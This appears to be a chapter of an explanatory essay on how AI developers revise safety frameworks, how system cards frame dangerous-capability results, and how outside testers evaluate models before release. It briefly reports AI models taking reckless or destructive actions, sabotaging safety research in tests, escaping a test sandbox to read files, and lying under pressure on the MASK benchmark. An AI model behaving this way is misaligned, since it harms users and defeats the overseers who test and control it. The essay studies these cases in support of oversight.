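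Version 3.0 replaced hard commitments with regular risk reports and a public list of goals on which Anthropic grades itself. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, one goal was to build an internal method that found ways around its weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic set a target date of 1 January 2027 and marked the goal complete in October 2026. Readers can hold the company to a goal this specific, though missing one would not have stopped a release.

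### The pressure to find nothing

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave another reason for rewriting it. In a passage quoted by Gallagher, he wrote that the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". A finding that a model had crossed a threshold could have forced a ruinous slowdown while competitors carried on. Karnofsky added that he didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls under this pressure.

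Karnofsky's account is plausible because it had become hard to judge whether a model had crossed a threshold. Version 2.2 had a threshold for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but conceded that ruling this out was getting harder and that it had relied on assessments "more subjective than we would like". Pressure influences subjective judgements most. Outsiders cannot confirm Karnofsky's view that the staff resisted it. He was close enough to the decisions to know more than outsiders do, but that closeness could also have made him partial.

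If Karnofsky is right, a strict threshold can make a safety report less informative. Staff who know that a worrying result will halt the company may design easier tests or read the results generously. Removing the penalty could make them more candid, but someone else would then have to act on their warnings.

### A legal document and a voluntary one

SB 53 makes published frameworks binding, but Anthropic's changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy mostly don't raise legal questions, because Anthropic uses a separate document to satisfy the law. It published that document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, shortly before SB 53 took effect. Gallagher, of the Midas Project, describes the framework as much thinner than the policy. It defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them.

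Anthropic could therefore drop its promise to pause without changing the legal document. Anthropic says it keeps the documents separate so that the voluntary policy can focus on the gravest risks and not grow to cover every legal duty. This reasoning has some merit, since companies have reason to keep enforceable promises vague. But a reader who sees that Anthropic "complies with its framework" needs to know which framework is meant, since compliance with the thinner one proves little. OpenAI has since published a separate document for legal purposes too, its Frontier Governance Framework.

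### A threshold that moved as the models approached it

Version 3.0 also replaced the threshold that had been hard to rule out for Opus 4.6. The new threshold was a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one year. A model that could replace junior researchers without doubling the pace of progress would have crossed the old threshold but not the new one. Anthropic announced the change two weeks after admitting the difficulty. The practical effect was limited. If a model crossed the old threshold, Anthropic had to argue in writing that the model was unlikely to do harm by pursuing its own goals, and it had already promised such reports for its most capable models.

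Anthropic then revised the new threshold twice, in April and July 2026. In version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it counts the threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The alternative is a doubling in the pace of progress, under these conditions:

- Anthropic observes the doubling or expects it.
- The pace is double both what Anthropic would expect without significant AI help and the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help.
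- It is plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.
- Progress seems likely to accelerate further if the trend continues.

Some invented figures show why the baseline matters. Suppose AI progress ran at 10 units a year from 2018 to 2024, then at 15 for a few years because companies bought more computers. Under the February wording, the threshold would be 20, twice the earlier pace. Under the July wording, it would be 30, twice the fastest pace without AI help. A pace of 22 would cross only the February threshold. Anthropic also specified in July that it would not count a case in which AI dramatically sped up research but other factors slowed it enough to keep the overall pace constant. It argued that such a trend might simply continue, whereas the threshold was meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement.

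The July wording is easier to meet in one respect, because Anthropic can act on a doubling it expects instead of waiting for one to appear in its data.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, observed that the definitions had changed from fairly simple statements to more detailed ones. Detail normally helps outsiders, but this change came awkwardly close to an assessment. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic's August risk report assessed its models as they stood on 15 July. Anthropic concluded that the models had not met the threshold, though SiliconANGLE reported that the company was less confident of this than before.

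METR, which reviewed the unredacted version, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, adds that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 times from Anthropic's private figures, just short of the required doubling, and that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards "not crossed". With a result that close, the choice of baseline could easily determine whether the threshold was crossed.

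On 10 November, in a filing for its planned share sale, Anthropic disclosed that it had determined the threshold was met, based on what it expected from future models. This makes it harder to argue that Anthropic rewrote the threshold to avoid ever meeting it. Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic judged that this model had not met the threshold. The two statements are compatible, since the card is about one model and the filing is about the company's overall pace, but a reader who saw only the card would have missed the filing's more important conclusion.

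The threshold for new biological and chemical weapons also changed, in May 2026, and here the two versions differ in opposite directions.

| | February 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Significantly help attackers, such as a moderately resourced team with experts | Stand in for scarce world-leading specialists, so that a well-resourced team need not recruit one |
| Size of the possible harm | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19, or worse |

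A model that sped up an expert team without replacing its best scientist might have crossed the February threshold but would not cross the May one. A model that could replace that scientist, but only for a weapon about as deadly as COVID-19, would cross only the May threshold. The change therefore raised the threshold in one respect and lowered it in another. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists the new weapons and research thresholds in its introduction, where readers are likely to see them.

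### GPT-5.3-Codex and the meaning of "in conjunction with"

A developer can also reinterpret its framework without changing the wording. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programmers and the first it had rated High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had skipped safeguards against misalignment that its framework required for such a model. These safeguards are meant to protect against the model itself deceiving its users, sabotaging work or escaping its controls. Nolan (2026) reported the allegation and OpenAI's response in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*.

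| | OpenAI's framework | Midas Project | OpenAI's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the safeguards are due | For High cyber models in "large-scale internal deployment"; the description of the risk mentions long-range autonomy | When a model is High for cyber | Only when a High model also has long-range autonomy |
| Whether this model has that autonomy | Defined as carrying out a long series of harmful actions without human direction | OpenAI cannot show that it doesn't; a weaker predecessor already led tests of autonomous work | Indirect tests and expert judgement did not find it |
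| Whether the wording is clear | – | OpenAI should have clarified any doubt before release | The wording is ambiguous, and the system card clarifies it |

The dispute comes from a table in the framework. One column describes the risks from a High cyber model. One of these is that, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, a model able to get round OpenAI's controls could undermine the company's defences against every other risk. The next column lists the required safeguards, including those against misalignment, without making them conditional on long-range autonomy. OpenAI applied the condition in the risk column to the safeguards column.

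There is a case for this reading. The safeguards are meant to address the risk listed beside them, and that risk depends partly on autonomy. Elsewhere in the framework, under long-range autonomy, OpenAI wrote that a model rated High in any category would need a report on misalignment safeguards, which fits the idea that the two go together. Even so, the more natural reading is that the requirements apply unconditionally, because the list states no conditions. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, wrote on X that the text "doesn't look ambiguous to me". Gallagher reports that Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same conclusion.

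Under OpenAI's reading, the condition also adds little. A model can qualify as High by automating cyberattacks from start to finish against reasonably well-defended targets. It probably could not do that without long-range autonomy, which OpenAI defines using a cyberattack as its example. The condition therefore matters only for a model that qualifies the other way, by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of version 2, had already called the High cyber threshold vague.

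OpenAI also treated uncertainty inconsistently. It had no definite proof that GPT-5.3-Codex could automate whole attacks, but rated it High as a precaution. It also had no definitive test for long-range autonomy, and in that case it used the lack of proof as a reason to require less.

The Midas Project complained that OpenAI released the model to customers without misalignment safeguards, but the framework ties those safeguards to large-scale use inside OpenAI. Establishing a breach would therefore require knowing how widely OpenAI's staff were using the model. OpenAI had announced that its Codex team used early versions to debug the model's own training, which suggests considerable use, but outsiders don't have the company's records. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

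Readers of the system card could easily miss the problem, whichever reading of the text is right. According to Gallagher, OpenAI wrote in the introduction that it was "activating associated safeguards", but acknowledged only on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

### xAI's limit on lying

xAI set a threshold that anyone could check. In its framework of August 2025, it barred the deployment of a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK. This test first establishes what a model believes, then puts it under pressure to state something else and counts how often it does. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which according to Gallagher scored 71.9%.

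xAI's reason was that it had designed the model for coding, so the limit did not apply. MASK does concentrate on statements of fact under pressure, and a programmer's assistant may seldom face such situations. But xAI used the limit as a measure of whether people might lose control of a model. Gallagher argues that this risk is, if anything, greater with a model that acts on its own, and a coding assistant that misreports what it has done to someone's software could do plenty of damage. If xAI thought the test unsuitable for coding models, it could have written that exemption a week earlier and named another test for them.

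Its later model Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49%, one point below the limit. Gallagher calls this an "honesty rate", but comparing it with the limit makes sense only if it is the rate of lying. The score is also weak evidence that the model is within the limit. On a test of 1,000 questions, chance alone would often move the result by a point or two, so a second run might have put the model over.

Because xAI's threshold was a number, critics could show that the company had made an exception to it. METR found that most other developers rely much less on numerical scores. A company whose threshold is "meaningful assistance" can make the same kind of exception without anyone being able to prove it.

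### How graders rate the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

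The graders scored every company below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept, often because the company used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms. A developer can reinterpret such words without editing them, so comparing versions of the text will not reveal the change. The graders also found that some companies had weakened commitments without a clear justification, and that outsiders could not easily distinguish this from sensible adaptation without a log of changes.

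The grades measure what companies wrote, not what they did. Stelling and colleagues, who worked at the non-profit SaferAI, acknowledge that the scoring involves judgement and gives credit for including a commitment, whatever its quality. They also graded Anthropic before it dropped its promise to pause. METR's comparison, which gives no scores, also predates that change. In December 2025 it listed nine companies with conditions for halting deployment and eight with conditions for halting development, and Anthropic was in both groups.

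### When a revision is fair

Developers wrote the early thresholds for models that did not yet exist, so some of their guesses were bound to be wrong. OpenAI has pointed out that it published its framework well before any model approached the capabilities it described. A threshold that is too low causes false alarms, and one that measures the wrong thing can miss a real danger. Anthropic's first policy treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as a trigger for stronger safeguards. A year later, Anthropic decided that this ability, at the level it had specified, didn't justify those safeguards, and made it a trigger for further tests instead.

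In the same October 2024 revision, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its own three-month deadline, and it extended the deadline to six months. Anthropic appeared to do what critics fear, which is to miss a rule and then relax it, but it was unusually frank about the lapse. It explained that the short deadline forced staff to test often at the expense of testing well, so readers had the information they needed to dispute the decision.

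A developer should revise a threshold before it knows the result the revision will affect. OpenAI's reading of its cyber rule fails this standard, because OpenAI explained it in the same document that announced the High rating. xAI's exception for coding also fails it. Even a revision announced before the final results can mislead, because developers test models throughout training and may already know roughly what those results will be. A new threshold would be more convincing if it applied only to models whose training had not yet begun.

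The developer should also give reasons specific enough to dispute. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly do, but California gives developers 30 days to justify a change, so a developer can release a model before explaining the change.

Reporting the result under both the old and new versions of the threshold would settle most suspicions. Alder could write that its model broke into seven networks, which would have been High last year but is not High now. If it publishes that number, readers can apply either version themselves. That is harder when the threshold is a doubling in the pace of research, because readers would also need the baseline and the forecasts. Anthropic removed forecasts about future models from what METR could publish, on the grounds that they might help competitors. When such figures are private, the developer could ask a reviewer who has seen them to state publicly whether the result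 would have been different under the old wording.

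## Checking what the report emphasises and leaves out

Suppose Alder writes in its system card that its new model "showed limited ability to attack networks and remains below our high threshold". A reader who has checked the model's name, the date and the wording of the threshold still doesn't know what "limited" means. Alder could write the same sentence after a month of determined testing or after one afternoon with half the tools switched off.

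The most detailed checklist for testing such a sentence covers chemical and biological dangers. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed 28 criteria for reporting a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions or tasks. They consulted 23 experts, some of them from AI companies. A developer earns full, half or no credit on each criterion, and must put the information in the safety report itself so that readers need not search other papers. The criteria cover only reporting, so a developer could earn full credit for a complete description of a useless test.

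*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three researchers had helped write the standard, and they sent their assessments to the companies for comment before publishing.

### What should stand behind the sentence

STREAM begins with what the test measured. The developer should describe the attacker it has in mind, because a student trying to make a known virus faces different obstacles from a state laboratory designing a new one. It should also print at least one sample question. In the Claude Opus 4 report, Anthropic described a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons and the steps in making them. Reed and colleagues could not tell from that description whether the model had to recall facts or plan a project.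 They found no sample question in any of the three reports.

The developer should then state which scores would be strong evidence that the model has or lacks the dangerous ability, and whether it chose those scores before running the test. A model that fails an easy test would probably fail at the real task too, so an easy test is good for ruling a danger out, but passing it is much weaker evidence that the model has the ability.

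The answer format can change a test's result. OpenAI gave o3 virology questions on which it had to pick one correct answer. It scored 59%, the same as the older o1, which suggested that o3 was no better at solving laboratory problems. SecureBio, the non-profit behind the test, later gave both models the version it recommends, in which they must find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. OpenAI did not hide anything, because it had disclosed the format it used and SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 card came out. But few readers would have guessed that the easier format could mask a difference between the models.

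Testers also have to draw out what a model can do, which researchers call elicitation. A model that refuses to answer will score badly even if it could answer correctly, and a user who gets round the refusals will find it more capable than reported. A report should therefore list the version tested, the active safeguards, the tools, the number of attempts and the time allowed. None of the three reports described elicitation in full.

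To interpret a score, readers need a margin of error and something to compare it with. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether it was dangerous. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, Gemini had outscored the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the others. One of these comparisons makes Gemini look better than it should, because the virology experts took the harder version of the test.

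Finally, the developer should explain how the results led to its conclusion and what results would have led to a different one. Under STREAM, the developer should also report how long staff had to consider the results before release and whether they disagreed. No report stated concretely what would have changed its conclusion.

In their best-documented tests, OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, Anthropic 11 of 23 and Google 5 of 19. Combining the best practice from the three on each criterion would raise the total to 16 of 23, so developers could fix many of the gaps by copying one another. The three companies' reports were some of the most detailed available in spring 2025, and the researchers thought reporting was improving.

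### One score from a 2026 card

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 has extra safeguards for the general public, and a small number of approved partners can use Mythos 5 without some of them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair reports that Mythos 5 scored 0.56 on SecureBio's virology test, "well above the expert baseline of 0.221". Mythos Preview, an earlier model, had scored 0.57.

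| What STREAM asks for | What Anthropic's text gives | What a reader still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Danger and test | Help for people with basic scientific training in making known weapons; multiple-choice virology questions with images | A sample question |
| Threshold | A score at or above the experts' average is "notable" | A score that would rule the danger out |
| Elicitation | An earlier version, with its safeguards against harmful answers removed | The tools and number of attempts |
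| Size and uncertainty | One score for each model | The number of questions and runs, and a margin of error |
| Human comparison | The experts' average | Who they were and how they took the test |
| Conclusion | The result lends "some support" to a decision Anthropic would have made by default | What evidence would have reversed the decision |

A reader can fill some of these gaps from the 2025 paper in which SecureBio and its partners introduced the test. The full test has 322 questions. The experts were virologists who could use the internet and answered questions matched to their specialities, so their score of 0.221 is a demanding baseline.

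If Anthropic asked each of the 322 questions once, the margin of error on the model's score of 0.56 is about five points either way. Its 34-point lead over the experts is far too large to be chance, but its one-point deficit against Mythos Preview is too small to distinguish from chance. Anthropic also reported a six-point improvement over Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 0.50, but the margin of error on the difference between two such scores is nearly eight points. That margin would be smaller if the two models tended to get the same questions right, but checking this requires the individual answers.

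The missing details on elicitation are harder to fill in. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* states that the OpenAI model scored about 54% on the same test without Codex, the software that OpenAI supplies to help the model use tools. Anthropic's passage has no equivalent detail, so the scores of 54% and 56% are not a sound basis for ranking the two models. Anthropic also did not directly compare the tested version with the released one, though it expected their dangerous abilities to be broadly similar.

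These gaps do little harm because Anthropic had already decided to treat the model as dangerous in this respect and apply the matching safeguards. They would matter far more if Anthropic had used the score to argue that safeguards were unnecessary.

The next test's results have a more troubling gap. Anthropic tested whether the model could design DNA fragments that get past the checks DNA-synthesis companies run on orders. The model would reach the low level of concern by getting past at least one screening method for all ten pathogens, and the high level by getting past every method for any single pathogen. In the text, Anthropic reports that the model got past at least one method for two of the ten and so missed the low level. The paragraph doesn't rule out that the model reached the high level, since it could have got past every method for one of those two pathogens, but a reader would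 naturally assume that it missed both levels.

### When the developer has to weigh the evidence

Anthropic's judgement about new weapons was a closer call. It concluded that Mythos 5 could not replace a world-leading specialist and so did not cross the threshold, which Anthropic had reworded in May.

The best evidence that Mythos 5 might have crossed the threshold came from an exercise in defending crops. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours with the model to design a plan to protect rice against an engineered fungus. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease. Independent experts graded the plans, and two of the three non-specialist teams beat all three specialist teams. The graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

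If specialist knowledge made no difference, non-specialists would take the top two places 20% of the time. The result therefore fits Anthropic's reading that the model cancelled out the specialists' advantage. But with only three teams on each side, specialists could have had a moderate advantage and been unlucky. Anthropic also had no teams working without the model, so the number of days saved is the graders' estimate.

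On the other side, Anthropic reported that the model produced few new ideas, carried out plans after noticing flaws in them, and made errors that would have ruined a real project. Anthropic also gave less weight to the model's best results because AI tends to do worse in real work than on tests. This is a fair point, but it applies to any good test score, so a developer that relies on it should state what score would outweigh it. Anthropic did not say what combination of results would have put Mythos 5 over the threshold, so outsiders can only judge whether its reasoning is plausible.

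Anthropic did at least state its doubt in the card's executive summary, where it called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also gave Fable 5 new filters for advanced biology.

### What reaches the summary

Readers can detect selective emphasis by comparing a developer's announcement, the card's summary and the detailed results. In its launch announcement for the two models, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5's level of misaligned behaviour, such as deceiving users, was low and similar to that of Opus 4.8. In the card's summary, it added that the model did slightly worse than Mythos Preview, and that it sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal and showed internal signs of knowing that they were wrong. People who read only the announcement would not have learned that an earlier model had done better, although Opus 4.8 is a reasonable comparison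 because the general public was already using it.

The results on self-harm show how a summary can be accurate for some users and misleading for others. Anthropic tested the models in long conversations about suicide and self-harm:

| Model | Appropriate responses through the API, without added instructions | Appropriate responses on Anthropic's own chat site |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 58% | 96% |
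| Opus 4.8 | 61% | 85% |
| Mythos Preview | 70% | Not available there |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 74% | 82% |

In the summary, Anthropic acknowledged "some regressions" in this area and wrote that updates to the instructions on its chat site had largely dealt with them. That is true for people who use the site, but other companies that build products on the API don't get those instructions automatically. Anthropic's advice that they add similar safeguards appears on page 80. The decline is uncertain because the margins of error in the API column range from 9 to 14 points, but Anthropic's reviewers also thought the new model handled these conversations slightly worse.

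Simula, a Norwegian research institute, examined the card in July 2026 and compared it with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. According to Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic disclosed several declines in safety "quietly beneath a reassuring headline". Simula also found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results because the results depended on private methods, large computing budgets or settings unavailable to customers. It saw similar problems across the industry, including comparable safety declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5.

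Simula judged that Anthropic disclosed more than OpenAI or Google about how its model compared with competitors' models and about contamination, which is the presence of test answers in a model's training data. But when Simula compared the card with Anthropic's earlier cards, it found that Anthropic had stopped disclosing some details about contamination.

The card supports part of the criticism. Simula wrote that Mythos 5 was worse at resisting prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. In the summary, Anthropic highlighted the best result yet on one outside benchmark for this. It also wrote that the model came between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview on tests of coding and computer use, so it did worse than one of them. Both descriptions are defensible, but Anthropic introduced only the good result with "Notably".

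Simula also wrote that the UK AI Security Institute had found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research, a claim that needs more context. The institute reported that the model did not compromise such research unprompted. The sevenfold figure presumably comes from separate tests in which the model had to continue a record of work where the sabotage had already begun. Simula's summary doesn't give the rates, so the rise could be from 1% to 7% or from 10% to 70%.

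Simula's article contains no reply from Anthropic, but a revision listed in the card's change log partly addresses one complaint. Simula had criticised a safeguard that made the model perform worse on some advanced tasks without telling users. On 11 June, two days after the release, Anthropic revised the card to say that its apps now pass requests about building frontier models to an older model and notify the user, while the API normally refuses them and gives a reason.

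### Why length is a poor measure

The card is 319 pages long. Zvi Mowshowitz, who has reviewed many system cards, wrote in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that he had to "skip over various things" because of its length. If he skips parts of a card, a busy official will skip more, and may miss a worrying result on page 79 even though Anthropic disclosed it.

Much of a long card may also have little to do with danger. In this one, the chapter on general abilities such as coding and finance is 56 pages long, while the chapter on weapons, automated research and a model acting against its users is 42. A developer can lengthen its card simply by adding benchmarks the model does well on.

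Short cards can leave out important results. Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro was easy to read in full but contained no results on biological weapons. The number of STREAM's questions that a developer answers and whether its worst result appears in the summary are better guides than the number of pages.

### What surveys of many reports found

Reading one model card closely takes hours, so some researchers have instead counted which topics appear across many cards. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) examined 100 model cards from Hugging Face.

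| Topic | Share of the 100 cards that mention it |
|---|---|
| Model design, computing needs, performance measures | Over 90% each |
| Safety evaluation | About 65% |
| Bias and fairness | About 60% |
| Uses for which the model is unsuitable | About 60% |
| Interpretability, or how the model reaches its answers | About 20% |

They wrote that the categories critical to safety often fell below 50%, but of the figures they give in the text, only the one for interpretability did. More worryingly, many of the cards that mentioned safety evaluation covered it only superficially. Few of the models on Hugging Face come from frontier developers, so we can learn little about OpenAI or Anthropic from these percentages.

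The same researchers had three language models search public documents on 50 models, some of them from frontier developers, and vote on how fully the documents covered each topic. xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80%. Out of 200 possible points on each topic, the 50 models together lost 148 on deception and 116 on child safety. The exercise cost less than $3, so others could repeat it often. But voting on whether a document looks detailed is a rough measure, and it doesn't distinguish good tests from bad ones.

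Researchers at Stanford and other universities compile the broader Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which they score each company on 100 indicators of openness, including about training data, computing power, risks and how people use the model. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney shared last place with 14. Part of the fall reflects stricter indicators and the addition of companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. Even so, companies were particularly secretive about their training data and about what happened after they released their models.

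xAI came close to the top of the Atlas and joint last in the Index. The Atlas gives most weight to safety topics, on which xAI publishes something, and the Index includes many questions about data and business practices, on which it publishes very little. A claim that a company is "transparent" therefore means little without the list of questions.

In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) checked about 102,000 published results, mostly on general abilities, for the settings needed to repeat each test. At least one basic setting was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, test and measure. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported on the same test, the outsiders had supplied 16.6% of the settings and the developers none. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and test, only one party had published a result, so a reader had no other party's result to check it against.

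Sometimes a developer leaves out a whole category of danger, and the omission is easy to miss in a long report on other dangers. In November 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared eight developers' tests and found that Anthropic had run no chemical weapons tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5. By June 2026, Anthropic had added such tests. For Mythos 5, it had chemists probe the model for dangerous help, and compared seven chemists who used the model with three who had only the internet.

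### Counting the results that nobody published

These surveys can reveal a missing topic or setting, but not a test that a developer ran and never mentioned. Medical researchers have a way to detect such omissions in drug trials.

In a 2008 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Erick Turner and colleagues compared the verdicts of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on 74 trials of 12 antidepressants with what had appeared in medical journals. Companies had registered these trials with the FDA and had to submit the results when they sought approval for the drugs. The FDA also had the original plans, so its reviewers could judge each trial by the outcome the company had chosen in advance.

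| FDA's verdict | Trials | Published in agreement with the FDA | Published as if positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

A doctor who read every published trial would have found that 48 of 51, or 94%, were positive. In the FDA's files, only 38 of 74, or 51%, were positive. The published trials also made the drugs look about a third more effective than the full set did. Turner's team could not tell how much of this was because companies and researchers didn't submit results, and how much was because journals rejected them.

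They could calculate the bias only because the FDA had a full list. No government has a full list of AI tests. California receives summaries of a developer's risk assessments, and the European AI Office receives fuller reports than the public does, but in both cases the developer decides which tests to include. A reader who doesn't know how many tests Alder ran can't work out how much to discount its best result.

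A full list would also be harder to compile. A drug trial needs hundreds of patients and doctors at many hospitals, so a company can't easily hide one. Alder's staff can run twenty mock networks overnight, change the instructions and run them again on the next version of the model. They would have to decide which runs counted as tests. Some only check that the software works, and recording every run would make the list unusable.

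### What a developer may fairly withhold

A full account of a biological or hacking test can help attackers and competitors. Publishing the questions can also ruin the test, because later models may learn the answers in training.

McCaslin and colleagues accept all of these reasons for withholding details, but try to limit how much is withheld. A developer can print one sample question with the name of the pathogen and the key steps blacked out, which still shows readers how hard the test is. If it has to withhold more, it can give the details to an independent body, such as a government institute, and publish that body's statement about them. The developer then gets the same credit as if it had published the details. The statement's value depends on how much the body saw and whether it was free to criticise.

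Safety and competition don't explain most of the gaps in the virology passage. An attacker gains nothing from learning how many questions a test has, how often the developer ran it or who the human experts were, and the developer could report these facts in two or three sentences. There is a stronger case for keeping elicitation methods secret. The case is weakest for the results that would have changed the developer's mind, because a developer can usually describe those as scores.

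### Registering tests in advance

To get full credit under STREAM, a developer must also state whether it recorded, before testing, which results would raise its estimate of the risk. The record can be public or held by a credible outside body. In an invented example from McCaslin and colleagues, a developer lists five possible results and agrees that any three of them would put the model in a higher category.

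Alder could do the same before testing its next model. It would file a plan with the UK institute stating the number of mock networks, the tools and time allowed, the number of attempts and the threshold of five break-ins. Readers would then know how many tests to expect and would notice if a result was missing or the threshold had changed. Alder could still run extra tests when something surprised it, provided it labelled them as unplanned. It could also change its interpretation if it disclosed the change.

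Some evidence from medicine suggests that registration affects what trials report. In 2015 Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined large heart-disease trials funded by a US government institute. Before researchers had to register their main outcome, 17 of 30 trials found a significant benefit. Afterwards, 2 of 25 did. Other things changed over the same decades, so registration may not explain the whole drop. Registration also works badly if nobody checks the published results against the plans. Ben Goldacre and colleagues did this for 67 trials in leading medical journals and found only nine had reported their outcomes correctly.

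AI developers could evade a register more easily than drug companies can. Alder could run its tests privately, then register only those that the model had passed. A fixed list of tests for every new model would make this harder. But fixed lists go out of date as models improve and attackers find new methods, so Alder would need a way to add and retire tests openly.

Reed and colleagues recognise that a developer may need to weigh many kinds of evidence together, and would accept a published, non-binding list of results that normally signal a higher risk. OpenAI already sets such "indicative thresholds" internally.

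Some developers already have the beginnings of a register, though they don't call it one. For Mythos 5, Anthropic reused three virology and DNA tests from earlier cards, with only technical repairs. In a test of RNA sequence design, it found two new measures that separated recent models better, but it kept applying its benchmarks to the old measures so that readers could compare results. Anyone can therefore compare successive cards to find tests that have disappeared. A developer may have dropped a test because every new model gets nearly full marks on it, and the card could say so in one sentence.

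## Testing by outside evaluators before release

Comparing successive cards can show that a developer has dropped a test, but not whether it ran the remaining ones well. Outside evaluators can check this by testing the model themselves. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for frontier developers, describes such evaluations as a way to confirm safety claims and make the methods more independent.

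Outside evaluations are still a minority of those in system cards. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces 519 evaluations in 75 system cards to the organisations behind them, and 68% were the developer's own. The same few outside organisations appear in several developers' cards, and some receive funding from developers whose models they help to evaluate.

A second test adds the most information when its errors are unrelated to those of the first. After one reassuring test by Alder's own staff, the chance that its model was dangerous fell from 20% to 5%. If an outsider using different mock networks is as accurate as Alder and also gets a reassuring result, the chance falls to about 1%. But if the outsider has only a few days and would miss 60% of dangerous models instead of 20%, the same result lowers the chance only from 5% to about 4%.

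### How an outside evaluation runs

Suppose an AI developer called Alder asks an outside group to test its new model for hacking ability a month before release. They sign an agreement covering confidentiality, the dates and what the group may publish. The group usually chooses its own tests, but Alder decides almost everything else, including which version of the model to supply, which safeguards are on and when access ends.

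The version of a model that evaluators receive can determine the result, because refusals can hide what the model can do. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the British government's AI Security Institute asked for a "helpful only" version, which doesn't refuse, and the version customers would get. It also wanted to switch safeguards on and off and to train the model further, since extra training can bring out abilities that ordinary questions miss.

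Outside testers may rely heavily on the developer for evidence, as METR did when it assessed how much AI research Claude Mythos 5.1 could automate. Anthropic released the model on 1 September 2026. Most of METR's evidence was background knowledge of earlier models and information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR also ran three tests through an API that showed the model's reasoning. The model did much better than earlier Claude models in a contest to train a small language model quickly, but fell short of experts on the other two tests, which needed more judgement. METR concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

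Anthropic printed METR's account in the system card, so readers can compare it with Anthropic's summary. Anthropic wrote in the summary that the model's effect on the pace of the company's research was "in line with current trends" and that METR's findings were "consistent with this assessment". METR did doubt that the model could drastically speed up AI research. But it also wrote that the training contest pointed to an "above-trend increase" in some relevant abilities, though it allowed that Anthropic might have trained the model on similar tasks. METR had not tried to measure how much the model sped up researchers. Anthropic's summary is defensible, but readers don't learn of the above-trend result until page 41.

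METR also cautioned that it had used one source it could not disclose and had not tried to verify whether the model complied with any threshold in Anthropic's policies.

Outside testers can also find behaviour they weren't looking for. While testing Mythos 5.1, an outside partner saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox (the sealed-off test environment) and read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity and reported it in the card's summary.

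### How long testers get

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, collects the access times that developers and testers had published up to April 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 did most of the work on the list and its human editor made spot checks, but the list quotes the original documents. All the times below come from it except the one for Mythos 5.1, which comes from Anthropic's card. The last column converts the times into approximate business days.

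| Model | Outside tester | Published access or testing time | Business days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | 5 |
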